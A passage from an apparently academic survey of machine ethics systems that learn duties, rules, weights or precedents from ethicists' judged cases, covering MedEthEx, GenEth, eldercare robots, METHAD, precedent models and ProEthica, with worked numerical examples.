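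With so few examples, each one can change what the program learns. If the ethicists had decided that the doctor should accept the refusal of surgery, the program would have kept the three clauses it had after the chemotherapy case, none of which sets a minimum for beneficence. A health worker following those clauses would never challenge a refusal solely because the patient would lose a benefit.

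Cropper and Dumančić call it a common misconception that inductive logic programming cannot handle mislabelled examples, since most systems can accept a rule that gets a few of them wrong. That tolerance would not help with these four cases. Only the surgery case shows that a large loss of benefit can be enough, and a program allowed to disregard one verdict in four might disregard a correct one.

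The learned rule also depends on which patients are used for training. The 2009 article uses a milder version of the religious patient, whose untreated illness would lead only to complications unlikely to be severe. His case is (−2, −2, 3). If he had replaced the man with the deadly infection, the surgery patient's clause would have needed only a beneficence minimum of 3, which excludes all four negatives without a minimum for autonomy. The program favours clauses with few minimums, so it would favour this shorter one. But trying to persuade the man with the deadly infection has the differentials (4, 4, −3), which meet the shorter clause, while accepting his refusal still meets the clause about full autonomy. The rule would therefore prefer each action to the other. The team avoided this by training on the most extreme fully autonomous refusal that the scale allows.

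### Why weights cannot do the same

A more familiar way to balance duties is to score an action on each duty, multiply each score by a fixed weight and add up the results. The same team had built such a program, called W.D., in 2004. According to Tolmeijer and colleagues, the user scored each action on Ross's duties, and W.D. chose the action with the highest weighted sum.

The team used inductive logic programming in MedEthEx partly because they believed that weights of this kind cannot express how the duties relate. The journal article cites an earlier paper for this claim but does not prove it. The derivation here needs only the published table of training cases.

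Let n, b and a be the weights of non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The weighted sum of the differentials must be positive in every training case, since each differential is the preferred action's score minus the rejected one's:

- antibiotic: −4n − 4b + 3a > 0, so n + b < ¾a
- symptom relief: −2b + 2a > 0, so b < a
- chemotherapy: 2n + 2b − 2a > 0, so n + b > a
- surgery: 4b − 2a > 0, so a < 2b

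The symptom-relief and surgery cases together require b < a < 2b, which is possible only if a and b are both positive. The antibiotic case requires n + b < ¾a, and the chemotherapy case requires n + b > a. These cannot both hold when a is positive, so no set of weights fits all four verdicts, even if some weights are zero or negative.

There is a quick way to check the result. Count the antibiotic case twice, the symptom-relief case twice, the chemotherapy case four times and the surgery case once, and add up the differentials:

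- non-maleficence: −8 + 0 + 8 + 0 = 0
- beneficence: −8 − 4 + 8 + 4 = 0
- autonomy: 6 + 4 − 8 − 2 = 0

Whatever the weights are, the nine weighted sums must therefore add up to 0. Nine positive numbers cannot do that.

Adding a cut-off doesn't remove the contradiction either. Suppose the program prefers an action only when its weighted sum is above some number t. If the preferred action's sum is s, the reversed case's sum is −s, so s must be above t and −s must not be. If t is zero or more, s is positive because it is above t. If t is negative, s is positive because −s is at most t. Either way, the weights must satisfy the same four inequalities, which leads to the same contradiction.

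The proof depends on the scores, though, and shows little about how ethicists themselves weigh duties. Between the chemotherapy case and the antibiotic case, the differentials for harm and benefit double from 2 to 4, while the one for autonomy rises only from 2 to 3. A weighted sum therefore cannot let a fully autonomous refusal outweigh a death. If the scale gave a fully autonomous refusal a differential of 7 instead of 3, weights of 11 for non-maleficence, 6 for beneficence and 10 for autonomy would reproduce all 18 verdicts. In the antibiotic case, for example, the sum would be −44 − 24 + 70 = 2, which favours accepting the refusal.

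Someone would then have to justify the 7. A weighted sum requires a number for how much more a fully autonomous refusal counts than a confused one, and ethicists may not be able to give one. The clauses compare each differential separately with a minimum, so they require only the order of the grades.

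## Finding the relevant duties in dialogue with an ethicist

The designers of MedEthEx fixed its three duties and their scales before giving the program any verdicts. GenEth, which Anderson and Anderson published in 2014 and extended in 2018, starts with no duties and builds up the list, along with a scale for each duty, as an ethicist enters cases.

A GenEth session begins with a type of dilemma and two possible actions. For each case, the ethicist enters which action is right, which features matter and to what degree each is present. From these answers, GenEth infers a duty to maximise any feature that is present in the right action or absent from the wrong one, and a duty to minimise any feature that is present in the wrong action or absent from the right one. It then adds the case and its negative to the earlier ones and searches for a principle from scratch, raising minimums as MedEthEx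 did.

### Taking over from a driver

In the Andersons' worked example, a driver is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something. The car must either take control or leave the driver in charge.

In the first case, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. The ethicist names three features: preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. Taking control scores (1, −1, −1) on these and leaving the driver in charge scores (1, −1, 1). The car should leave the driver in charge, so the differentials are (0, 0, 2). A minimum on the autonomy differential alone separates this case from its negative. At this point the car would never take over, since taking over always reduces the driver's autonomy.

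In the second case, the driver has been going in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the car should take control. The differentials are (0, 2, −2). The negative, (0, −2, 2), meets the existing clause's minimum for autonomy, so GenEth has to add a minimum for staying in lane to that clause. It then needs a new clause to cover the second case itself.

The third driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, and the car should not interfere. This case introduces two features, keeping within the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. With the new duties listed last, the differentials are (0, 0, 2, −2, 2). The existing principle gives the right answer, so GenEth adds the duties to its list without using them in a clause.

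The fourth driver is alone and starts to brake for a bale of hay. A vehicle close behind will run into the car if it brakes suddenly, and there is no room to change lanes. The car should take control, which presumably means hitting the hay. Both options lead to a collision, but one is worse, and a scale from −1 to 1 has only one grade of violation. The ethicist therefore widens the scales for collisions and harm to run from −2 to 2. Taking control scores (−1, 0, −1, 0, 2) and leaving the driver in charge scores (−2, 0, 1, 0, −2), so the differentials are (1, 0, −2, 0, 4).

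| Case entered | Features or scales added | Principle afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear lane | collision, lane, autonomy (−1 to 1) | autonomy ≥ −1 |
| 2. Drifting | none | lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1; or lane ≥ 1 |
| 3. Hospital | speed, harm (−1 to 1) | unchanged |
| 4. Hay bale | collision and harm widened (−2 to 2) | lane ≥ 1; or lane ≥ −1, autonomy ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −3; or collision ≥ 1 |

All five duties are duties to maximise, so a positive number under "harm" means that the preferred action prevents harm better.

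The four-case principle fits every verdict so far, but it would be dangerous in a car. In the Andersons' sixth case, there is a person in front of the car, and the driver can't change lanes and has not begun to brake. The verdict is that the car should take control. But leaving the driver in charge, compared with taking control, has the differentials (0, 0, 2, 0, −2). These meet the clause with three conditions, so a car following the principle would leave the driver in charge and hit the person. The car should also take control in their fifth case, where the driver is greatly exceeding the speed limit for no apparent reason.

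### Six cases and five clauses

From all six cases, GenEth learns a principle with five clauses:

1. lane ≥ 1
2. collision ≥ 1
3. harm ≥ 1
4. speed ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −1
5. lane ≥ −1, autonomy ≥ −1, speed ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −1

| Case | Right action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm | Clause met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear lane | leave | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2. Drifting | take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
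| 3. Hospital | leave | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4. Hay bale | take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 and 3 |
| 5. Greatly speeding | take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 6. Person ahead | take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The first case satisfies clause 5 and the fifth satisfies clause 4, but Anderson and Anderson match them the other way round. The first case fails clause 4 because its speed differential is 0, and the fifth fails clause 5 because its autonomy differential is −2. Anderson and Anderson took the matches from the software's graph, which probably numbers the last two clauses in the opposite order.

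The negative cases explain the remaining conditions. Clause 4 includes a minimum for harm because without it the car would take control from the driver on the way to hospital. In clause 5, the minimum for lane excludes the reversed case of the drifting driver, the minimum for autonomy excludes the reversed clear-lane case, the minimum for speed excludes the reversed speeding case, and the minimum for harm excludes the reversed case of the person ahead.

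But the six verdicts don't fully determine the principle. Suppose a driver is slightly over the limit, and speed scores 1 for taking control and −1 for leaving the driver in charge. Taking control has the differentials (0, 0, −2, 2, 0), which meet clause 4, so the car takes over. None of the verdicts required this, because the fifth case concerned a driver far over the limit. If clause 4 required a speed differential of at least 3 and clause 5 allowed one as low as −3, the principle would still fit all six verdicts, but the car would leave this driver in charge. When the Andersons later asked a panel of ethicists about a driver mildly over the limit, most agreed with the program's answer, but the program had not learned that answer from a verdict. The Andersons call such answers provisional and expect further cases to refine the principle.

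The scores are also open to question. The hay bale case has a harm differential of 4, while the case of a person about to be run over has only 2. It is hard to see why hitting a pedestrian should count as the smaller harm. This possible mistake doesn't affect the learned principle, because a differential of 1 is enough to satisfy clause 3.

### When two cases look the same

The order in which the ethicist enters the cases determines when the program needs a new feature. Suppose the case of the person in front of the car had come second, when GenEth had only collision, lane and autonomy as features. The Andersons score this case 0 on collision, apparently because that duty concerns damage to vehicles, so the differentials would have been (0, 0, −2), the exact negative of the first case. No principle could then fit both verdicts, because the first requires it to reject those differentials and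 the second requires it to accept them.

GenEth detects such contradictions and prompts the ethicist to resolve them. If both verdicts are right, the cases must differ in some way that the numbers don't reflect. A difference in kind calls for a new feature, and a difference in degree calls for a wider scale. Here the new feature would be harm to people.

The Andersons also used GenEth for medication reminders, where both kinds of repair were necessary. A patient refuses a medicine, and the machine must decide whether to notify an overseer. If missing the dose would harm the patient, the machine should notify. If the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable, the machine should not. The ethicist and the program arrive at three duties from these verdicts: minimise harm, maximise benefit and respect autonomy. In the comfort case, the differentials for not notifying are (0,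 −2, 2).

The ethicist then enters a medicine that would rid the patient of debilitating symptoms. This time the machine should notify, but on a scale from −1 to 1 the differentials for notifying are (0, 2, −2), the negative of the comfort case. The ethicist widens the scale for benefit to run from −2 to 2, which changes the new case to (0, 4, −2). The resulting principle, as Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give it, prefers notifying or not notifying if any of these clauses holds:

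- harm ≥ 1
- benefit ≥ 3
- harm ≥ −1, benefit ≥ −3 and autonomy ≥ −1

Another patient is due a medicine of small benefit but doesn't respond to the reminder at all. The machine should notify the overseer, but the differentials are again (0, 2, −2). Widening the scale for benefit would not help, since the medicine does no more good than in the comfort case. But this patient isn't interacting with the machine, so interaction becomes a fourth feature, with a differential of 2 in favour of notifying, and the principle gains a clause for it.

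An ethicist who can add a feature whenever two verdicts clash will always end up with a principle that fits the training cases, even if one of the verdicts was a mistake. This fit is therefore no evidence that the verdicts were right.

The scales also limit what the principle can express. Respect for autonomy has only one grade of satisfaction here, so a lucid refusal and a confused one get the same score. MedEthEx would let the man whose religion forbids antibiotics refuse a life-saving drug, but the medication principle would have the machine notify the overseer, because any harm is enough to require it. This may be right, since telling a doctor about a refusal is different from trying to change the patient's mind, but the dialogue included no case that tested this.

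### Why this kind of learner

GenEth could have used a more common learning method, such as a decision tree or a support vector machine. A decision tree applies a series of tests, for example whether one action keeps to the lane better than the other, and each result leads to another test or to a verdict. A support vector machine treats each case as a point in space, with one dimension per duty, and finds a boundary between the positive and negative cases.

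Anderson and Anderson chose inductive logic programming because it can handle relationships between duties that fixed weights cannot express, and because people can read the result. Support vector machines can also handle such relationships, but they offer almost no explanation of their answers. Another program can extract rules from them, but the rules may overlap or leave gaps, and some methods require setting aside part of the training data, which is a serious drawback with only six cases. The objection to overlap is less convincing, because GenEth's clauses also overlap, and the hay bale case meets two of them.

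Decision trees are readable, but the Andersons object that a tree trained on the six driving cases, however its questions are chosen, yields a rule that is harder to understand and covers fewer untested cases. Wide coverage is useful only if the extra answers are right, which cannot be checked against the training cases.

The driving cases also don't need anything more complicated than weights. The four medical cases ruled out any weighted sum, but a weight of 2 for lane and harm and 1 for each of the other duties gives the six driving cases totals of 2, 2, 4, 7, 2 and 2. All are positive, so the weighted sum picks the right action in each case. For this example, the stronger argument for clauses is that they are easy to read and that an ethicist doesn't have to defend exact weights.

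### From a principle to a robot

A principle compares two actions at a time, but a robot usually has several to choose from. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, call their solution case-supported principle-based behaviour. Each time the robot must choose an action, it scores every available action on every duty, uses the principle to sort the actions from most to least preferable, and carries out the best one, or any of the best if several tie. The clause that put this action ahead of another serves as a reason for the choice, and the judged cases from which the clause was learned support the choice by analogy. Sorting assumes that the principle never prefers each of two actions to the other, which the definition of a principle does not guarantee.

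Under this scheme, ethics affects everything the robot does. A principle that ranks actions can make the robot go and help someone, which a filter that only blocks forbidden actions cannot do. Even charging the battery is ranked against the other actions, because a robot with a flat battery can't help anyone.

The idea grew out of EthEl, the reminder system that used MedEthEx's rule. *ETHEL* (Anderson and Anderson, 2008) presented the system as a step towards ethical eldercare, and by 2010 the Andersons had a prototype running on Nao, a humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. In Scientific American, Anderson and Anderson (2010) describe Nao as the first robot programmed with an ethical principle. According to a blog post from that October, *machine ethics in scientific american* (2010), Nao could find a patient and walk over, bring the medicine, talk with the patient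 and e-mail an overseer.

Besides the details about timing and harm that EthEl needed, the overseer entered how much good the medicine should do and how soon that benefit would be lost. The program used these figures to raise or lower each action's scores as time passed, so an action that ranked low at noon could rank first by evening.

The 2015 article also describes an imagined day in a care home, where EthEl stops charging to visit the residents, fetches a nurse for someone in distress and accepts one man's request to take his medicine later. When he ignores a second reminder and will soon be in pain, EthEl tells a nurse. In that article, the Andersons tested only the learned principles. They used a questionnaire, which they call the Ethical Turing Test, to compare the principles' answers with those of five ethicists.

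### The robot with ten clauses

*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) reports on a later version, built both in simulation and as a physical robot. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes how that version works in enough detail for a reader to check a decision by hand.

The robot reduces its surroundings to ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as whether the battery is low or the patient has refused medicine. That allows up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 situations. A decision tree, trained on examples from the project's ethicist, uses these perceptions to score six actions on seven duties. The Andersons had rejected decision trees for learning the principle, but here the tree only supplies the scores that the principle compares. The ethicist's judgement therefore affects both the scores and the verdicts.

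Suppose it is time for a patient's medicine, the robot has reminded her, she has refused, and the battery is full. The robot can warn her that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer straight away, go and wait for another task, charge, engage her in some activity or remind her again. Two of the duties, avoiding a lack of interaction and preventing prolonged immobility, score 0 for every action. The others score as follows, with the actions in the order in which the principle ranks them:

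| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Minimise harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Warning and notifying differ only in autonomy, where warning is better by 1. This satisfies the principle's fifth clause, which allows an action to be at most 1 worse on readiness and no worse on anything else. Warning is preferable to seeking a task under the seventh clause. It is 2 better at minimising harm, where the clause requires at least 1, and 2 worse at doing good, which is the most the clause allows.

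The seventh clause sets no limit on the loss of autonomy, so an action is preferable whenever it is better at minimising harm and stays within the clause's limits on three other duties, however much it intrudes on the patient. The robot's principle is therefore closer to the medication principle than to MedEthEx, in which harm never outweighs a fully autonomous refusal.

In *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017) describe another moment, when reminding the patient honours a commitment and every other action breaks it. Reminding scores 1 on that duty and the others score −1, a differential of 2. The eighth clause requires a differential of at least 1 on commitments and allows an action to be up to 3 worse on readiness and 2 worse on doing good. Reminding meets these conditions against all five alternatives. None of them is preferred to reminding, because each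 is 2 worse on commitments and no clause allows an action to be more than 1 worse.

All of this depends on the robot's perceptions being correct. Liao and colleagues consider a robot whose sensors report that its battery is both low and fully charged. They add a rule that a "fully charged" reading overrides a "low" one only if the battery is working normally. When another perception indicates a fault, the robot treats the battery as low. Charging then scores 2 on readiness instead of 1, but warning the patient still comes first.

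Liao and colleagues say that the existing version of the robot still could not give the promised explanations of its choices, because much of the knowledge it used was only implicit. They propose to make this knowledge explicit as a set of arguments. Each action that satisfies at least one duty has an argument in its favour, and a better action attacks that argument on the basis of a clause. Warning, notifying and seeking a task all attack the argument for charging, but nothing attacks the argument for warning, so the robot should warn. The explanation for not charging is that warning minimises harm better, which outweighs the lost readiness and the intrusion on the patient's autonomy.

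From an explanation of this kind, a nurse who disagreed with the warning could see which clause applied and which duty had prevailed, but could not yet trace that result to the ethicists' judgements about particular patients. GenEth displays a graph that links each case to a clause it satisfies, but Liao and colleagues left a formal account of the link between principle and cases to future work.

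## Exceptions, weights and precedents as other ways to learn from judged cases

MedEthEx and GenEth use judged cases to learn clauses, which are lists of minimums. Other researchers have used verdicts to learn rules with exceptions, numerical weights, or priorities between reasons. Some programs only find the past cases that a person should read before deciding.

### Rules with exceptions

A care home might tell its staff to respect any refusal of medicine unless the patient is confused. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, hold that ethical rules are generally like this, defaults that tolerate exceptions. They write them in answer set programming, a logic language in which a rule can contain conditions that begin with "not". The program accepts such a condition as long as it has no grounds to believe the opposite. The care home's rule would look like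 this:

- respect(X) ← refusal(X), not confused(X)

If a robot is told only that a patient has refused, it concludes that it should respect the refusal. If a nurse then reports that the patient is confused, the robot withdraws the conclusion. Classical logic doesn't allow withdrawing it, because a new fact can never cancel a conclusion that already followed.

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, apply the idea to customer-service chatbots. Company codes ask for honesty and empathy but don't spell out what these require in a particular conversation. A trainer therefore types in customers' questions and possible replies, with a verdict on each reply. The system turns the sentences into logical facts and passes them to ILED, an inductive logic programming tool that can revise its rules as each new case arrives. Their example begins with four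 cases:

1. The chatbot calls a product a healthy way to lose weight, without evidence. The trainer judges this unethical, and the program starts with the crude rule that every answer is unethical.
2. The chatbot gives an answer that has supporting evidence, and the trainer accepts it. The program narrows its rule to answers without evidence.
3. The chatbot tells a customer that they will become fat without the product. This exploits emotions and spreads a false belief, and the trainer judges it unethical.
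4. The chatbot exploits emotions but spreads no false belief, and the trainer accepts the answer.

The program now has two rules:

- unethical(X) ← answer(X), not_SupportEvidence(X)
- unethical(X) ← answer(X), spreadFalseBelief(X)

Anyone can read these rules, but they allow a chatbot to exploit a customer's emotions as long as it says nothing false. Dyoub and colleagues wanted to permit emotional appeals but forbid manipulation through fear or sadness. They used the single label "exploits emotions" for both, so the program couldn't learn the difference from any set of verdicts.

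The rules also contain no real exception. Although "not_SupportEvidence" looks like a "not" condition, it is an ordinary fact that someone has to enter. With a true default, the program would treat any answer without recorded evidence as unsupported, and would reject the fourth answer, which the trainer accepted. The example shows that the program can revise a rule, but not that it can learn the kind of exception that led Dyoub and colleagues to choose the language. They report no accuracy figures and leave testing in real conversations to future work.

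These rules also differ from MedEthEx in judging one answer at a time. If every answer available to the chatbot breaks a rule, the rules don't determine which is the least bad.

### Weights on a causal map

Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) argue in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* that rules are poorly suited to hospital ethics, because so many factors interact that the list of rules would become long and convoluted. Their program, METHAD, advises on whether to carry out a treatment, in cases ranging from abortion to the withdrawal of life support. It uses a fuzzy cognitive map, a network in which every node stands for something people can name, such as the patient's age or the principle of autonomy. Each connection has a weight that sets how strongly one node raises or lowers another. The map has 21 nodes and 54 connections.

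The user enters facts such as how much the treatment would probably lengthen the patient's life, how it would affect their quality of life, and how capable the patient is of deciding. Each node multiplies the values it receives by the weights of the connections, adds the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped curve. The program repeats this until the numbers settle. An output of 0 means strong opposition to the treatment and 1 means strong support, with 0.5 as the dividing line.

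A calculation with made-up weights shows how much the program's advice depends on them. Suppose a competent patient refuses a treatment that would very probably save her life. The expected benefit has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 3, and her refusal has a value of 1 and a weight of −4. The total is 2.7 − 4 = −1.3, which the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), converts to 0.21, so the program advises against treating her. If the refusal had a weight of only −2, the total would be 0.7 and the output 0.67, and the program would advise treating her against her will.

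METHAD had trouble with this kind of case. When competent patients refused highly beneficial treatment, its outputs were 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists' answers. In many of its training cases, a large gain in life expectancy and few side effects went with a recommendation to treat, and it had not learned that a refusal can override these factors. Meier and colleagues reduced the error by adding variations of cases in which autonomy was decisive. MedEthEx doesn't have this problem, because its clause about fully autonomous refusals applies however great the harm.

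The training data came from 69 cases in published casebooks. Where a book didn't suggest an answer, the team's ethicists supplied the one they thought a clinical ethics committee would most likely give, so METHAD learns partly from predictions about committees. Meier and colleagues set the weights with a genetic algorithm. It starts with random sets of weights, keeps those whose outputs are closest to the ethicists' answers, combines them, makes a few random changes and repeats.

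They trained METHAD on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest, using three splits and ten training runs per split. It agreed with the ethicists on 92% of the training cases and 75% of the test cases. The gap isn't surprising, because the program had 54 weights to set and only about 46 original cases to learn from. Test accuracy was 92% for refusals of treatment, 60% for futile treatment and 27% for mental health, which had only three cases. The article doesn't compare these figures with the score of a program that always gives the more common answer, so it is hard to tell how good 75% is.

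### Weights on reasons

*Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) proposes a way to learn weights that is closer to how many philosophers describe moral decisions. A reason is a fact that counts for or against an action, with a certain weight. Other facts matter only because they change a reason's weight. An amplifier increases it, an attenuator reduces it and an undercutter cancels it.

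In their example, your mother gave you a piece of cake and made you promise to eat it. Your hungry niece is looking at it, but she stole a toy from another child earlier today. Your promise and the pleasure you would get from the cake are each reasons of weight 2 to eat it. Your niece's hunger (weight 3) and the pleasure she would get (weight 2) are reasons to give it to her, and her theft (weight 3) is a reason not to.

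Then two more facts come in. Your niece sincerely regrets the theft, which in the simplest version of the model subtracts 2 from that reason's weight. Your mother, seeing the hungry child, releases you from your promise, which cancels that reason entirely. Alcaraz and colleagues work out the case with both facts, and the others follow from the same weights:

| Situation | Eat the cake | Give it to your niece | Permissible |
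|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 + 2 − 3 = 2 | eat |
| She regrets the theft | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 | either |
| Your mother releases you | 0 + 2 = 2 | 3 + 2 − 3 = 2 | either |
| Both facts | 0 + 2 = 2 | 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 | give |

The released promise is a true exception, and a reader can see why it changes the answer. By contrast, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) point out in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that an agent that learns from rewards can justify an action only on the grounds that it maximised the reward.

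The learner starts with a diagram of which facts affect which reasons and actions, but without the weights. It also has a set of cases, each labeled with its permissible actions. A genetic algorithm tries 10 sets of weights at a time, with values from 0 to 5, and favors those that give the right answer in the most cases.

Alcaraz and colleagues tested this only on artificial data. They generated random diagrams with known weights, used them to decide 500 cases, hid the weights and trained the program on 200 of the cases. On the other 300, the program was right about 90% of the time when the diagram contained 50 reasons and modifying facts, and more than 80% of the time when it contained 100. Accuracy also stayed above 90% when the correct answer to each training case had a 40% chance of being replaced by a random one.

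That last result is only partly reassuring, because random errors tend to cancel out, while a mistake that ethicists share skews the judgments in the same direction every time. The artificial cases also came from the same kind of model that the program was trying to fit, so the experiments show that the search can find suitable weights if morality works this way, but they can't show whether it does.

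Much of the accuracy came from the diagram. When Alcaraz and colleagues gave every fact the same weight, without any training, the program got 62% to 73% of cases right. They attribute around 30 to 40 percentage points of accuracy to good weights, but subtracting their reported figures gives only 22 to 28 points. In a real application, experts would have to draw the diagram, so most of the ethical knowledge would come directly from them rather than from the verdicts.

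A learned weight of 3 has meaning only in comparison with the other weights. Doubling every weight in the cake example doubles all the totals and leaves every answer the same.

### Priorities set by precedent

Common-law courts balance reasons without assigning them numbers. A judge decides a case and states which reasons outweighed the others, and later judges must not contradict that ranking. *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (Canavotto and Horty, 2022) applies the same approach to machines.

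Each judged case lists the reasons on both sides, the ruling, and the judge's reasons for it. The ruling gives the judge's stated reasons priority over all the opposing reasons in that case taken together. This priority still holds if the winning side gains a reason or the losing side loses one.

Suppose a care home has to decide when its robot should tell a doctor that a resident has refused an antibiotic. Mrs Ames and Mr Bell both risk serious harm, and both have asked the staff to keep their illness private. Mrs Ames is confused, but Mr Bell is lucid.

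| Patient | Reasons to notify | Reason not to | Ruling and stated reasons | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs Ames | harm, confusion | privacy | notify, because of harm and confusion | harm and confusion > privacy |
| Mr Bell | harm | privacy | don't notify, because of privacy | privacy > harm |

The rulings are consistent, because the Ames ruling did not put harm alone above privacy. Mr Cole, who is confused and at risk of harm, then refuses his antibiotic and asks for privacy. An ethicist cites privacy and rules that the robot should not notify the doctor. This would set the priority "privacy > harm and confusion". The program searches the earlier rulings for the reverse priority, finds it in the Ames case and rejects the new ruling.

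The ethicist can still reach the same verdict by pointing to a relevant difference. If a nurse is due to see Mr Cole in ten minutes, the ethicist could give privacy and the nurse's visit as the reasons. No earlier ruling has put harm and confusion above those two reasons combined, so the program accepts the verdict and records the new priority. The exception is stored with its reason, and nobody has to rewrite an existing rule.

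The stated reasons matter as much as the verdict, because a program that learns only from verdicts can't tell which priority a ruling sets. If the judge in the Ames case had cited harm alone, the priority would have been "harm > privacy", and the Bell ruling would have been the inconsistent one.

The method works from the first case onwards, and it shows when the earlier rulings don't settle a question. If a confused patient wants privacy and is in no danger, neither ruling determines whether confusion outweighs privacy, so the ethicist is free to decide either way. A weighted program would give an answer even if its training cases didn't support one.

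A consistent set of rulings can still be wrong, and a bad early decision binds later judges as firmly as a good one. Judges who want to avoid a precedent can usually find some difference between the cases, and the program checks only whether that difference removes the contradiction, not whether it matters morally. GenEth's added features have the same weakness.

Someone also has to extract the reasons from each case. The AXAIS project, led by Ciabattoni, Horty and Mateis, aims to automate part of this work. According to the Austrian research funder WWTF, the project combines language processing, logic and legal reasoning to turn large collections of norms, such as traffic codes, into a form that machines can apply and explain.

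### Finding relevant cases without deciding them

To follow precedents, people first have to find the relevant ones. American engineers can search more than 650 opinions from the Board of Ethical Review of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). The society has had the board since 1954, and its seven licensed members interpret the society's code of ethics.

McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, describes SIROCCO, a program that retrieves codes and past cases relevant to a new situation. McLaren holds that principles such as "hold public safety paramount" are too abstract to apply by deduction. But when experts explain a decision, they often link a principle to particular facts, and together these links define the principle by its examples.

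Suppose an engineer learns that a building is unsafe and the client insists on secrecy. If the engineer describes the situation to SIROCCO, the program might return provisions on public safety and confidentiality, along with cases in which the board applied them, but it doesn't determine whether the engineer should speak out.

McLaren found that SIROCCO predicted the relevant codes and cases better than a version of itself without the links between principles and facts. It also did better than a program that searched the full text of the opinions. Users had to describe each case in a specially designed, limited language, but two people could still describe the same events differently. McLaren and Ashley (1999) built a web tool to make the descriptions more consistent, and tested how sensitive the first stage of retrieval was to small variations in them.

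Large language models can now write these descriptions. *ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026) builds on McLaren's approach with a system that extracts nine kinds of component from a case, including roles, obligations, actions and constraints. Formal definitions of each kind limit what the language model can produce, and a person reviews the results.

The example is an NSPE case about an engineer who used AI in a design without checking its output. In three passes, the system extracted 49 items about the context, 74 about what the engineer ought to do or was able to do, and 10 events and actions. The reviewer changed five definitions, approved three new categories and corrected one causal chain. The system then identified conflicts, such as between delivering on time and validating the design, and compared the case with 23 similar precedents.

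The text of that case included the board's analysis and conclusions, so the board had already picked out much of what mattered. An engineer with a new problem has only the facts. The example doesn't test whether the program can identify the lack of checking as morally relevant from the facts alone, which is a harder task.

Some evidence suggests that the extracted descriptions help with retrieval. In *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation*, Rauch (2026) found that searching with them recovered more of the precedents that boards had cited than searching by text similarity did. This is a sensible measure, though it counts a relevant case as a mistake if the board did not cite it.

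### Readability, exceptions and data

| What the program learns or finds | Readability | Exceptions | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with defaults | people can read every rule | a "not" condition can express them, but the chatbot example learned none | a few cases can produce a rule |
| Weights on a causal map | nodes have names, but many weights affect each answer | a strong weight may override the rest, with no guarantee | 69 cases gave 75% test accuracy |
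| Weights on reasons | a reader can check small sums by hand | experts mark which facts weaken or cancel a reason | 200 artificial cases, plus an expert's diagram |
| Priorities from precedent | each priority leads back to a ruling | a new reason can distinguish a new case | one case is enough to start, but gaps remain |
| Relevant past cases | people read the original opinions | people have to spot them | a large collection of opinions that cite codes and cases |

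The weighted methods handle conflicting verdicts best, because their weights are fitted to get the most cases right or to come closest to the ethicists' answers. This is useful when a conflict is only noise, but it can also hide a real disagreement between judges. The precedent model exposes every conflict and requires someone to resolve it.

Precedents and retrieval seem the better choice for a hospital ethics committee with time to deliberate, since the committee can read the earlier cases and decide whether they apply. A care robot alone with a patient at night can't do that, but with a default such as "notify the doctor unless the patient is lucid and in no danger", the staff would at least know in advance what the robot will do when no precedent settles the question.

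## Inferring constraints from demonstrations

A log of a nurse's medicine rounds contains no verdicts, so a program that learns from it has to work out what the nurse avoided on purpose. It can compare what she did with the fastest way to finish the job. If she keeps passing up a shortcut, she probably considers it unacceptable.

### Rewards, policies and constraints

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process. It has states (such as the places a robot can be), the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program searches for the policy with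 the highest expected total reward.

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that explains an expert's trajectories, but many reward functions can explain the same trajectories. As an extreme case, Scobee and Sastry (2019) note in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of zero at every step is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes all policies equally good.

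Scobee and Sastry assume that the program already has the main reward and must infer only what the expert refuses to do. This approach is now called inverse constrained reinforcement learning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the assumption is meant to reduce ambiguity, because different combinations of rewards and constraints can produce the same demonstrations.

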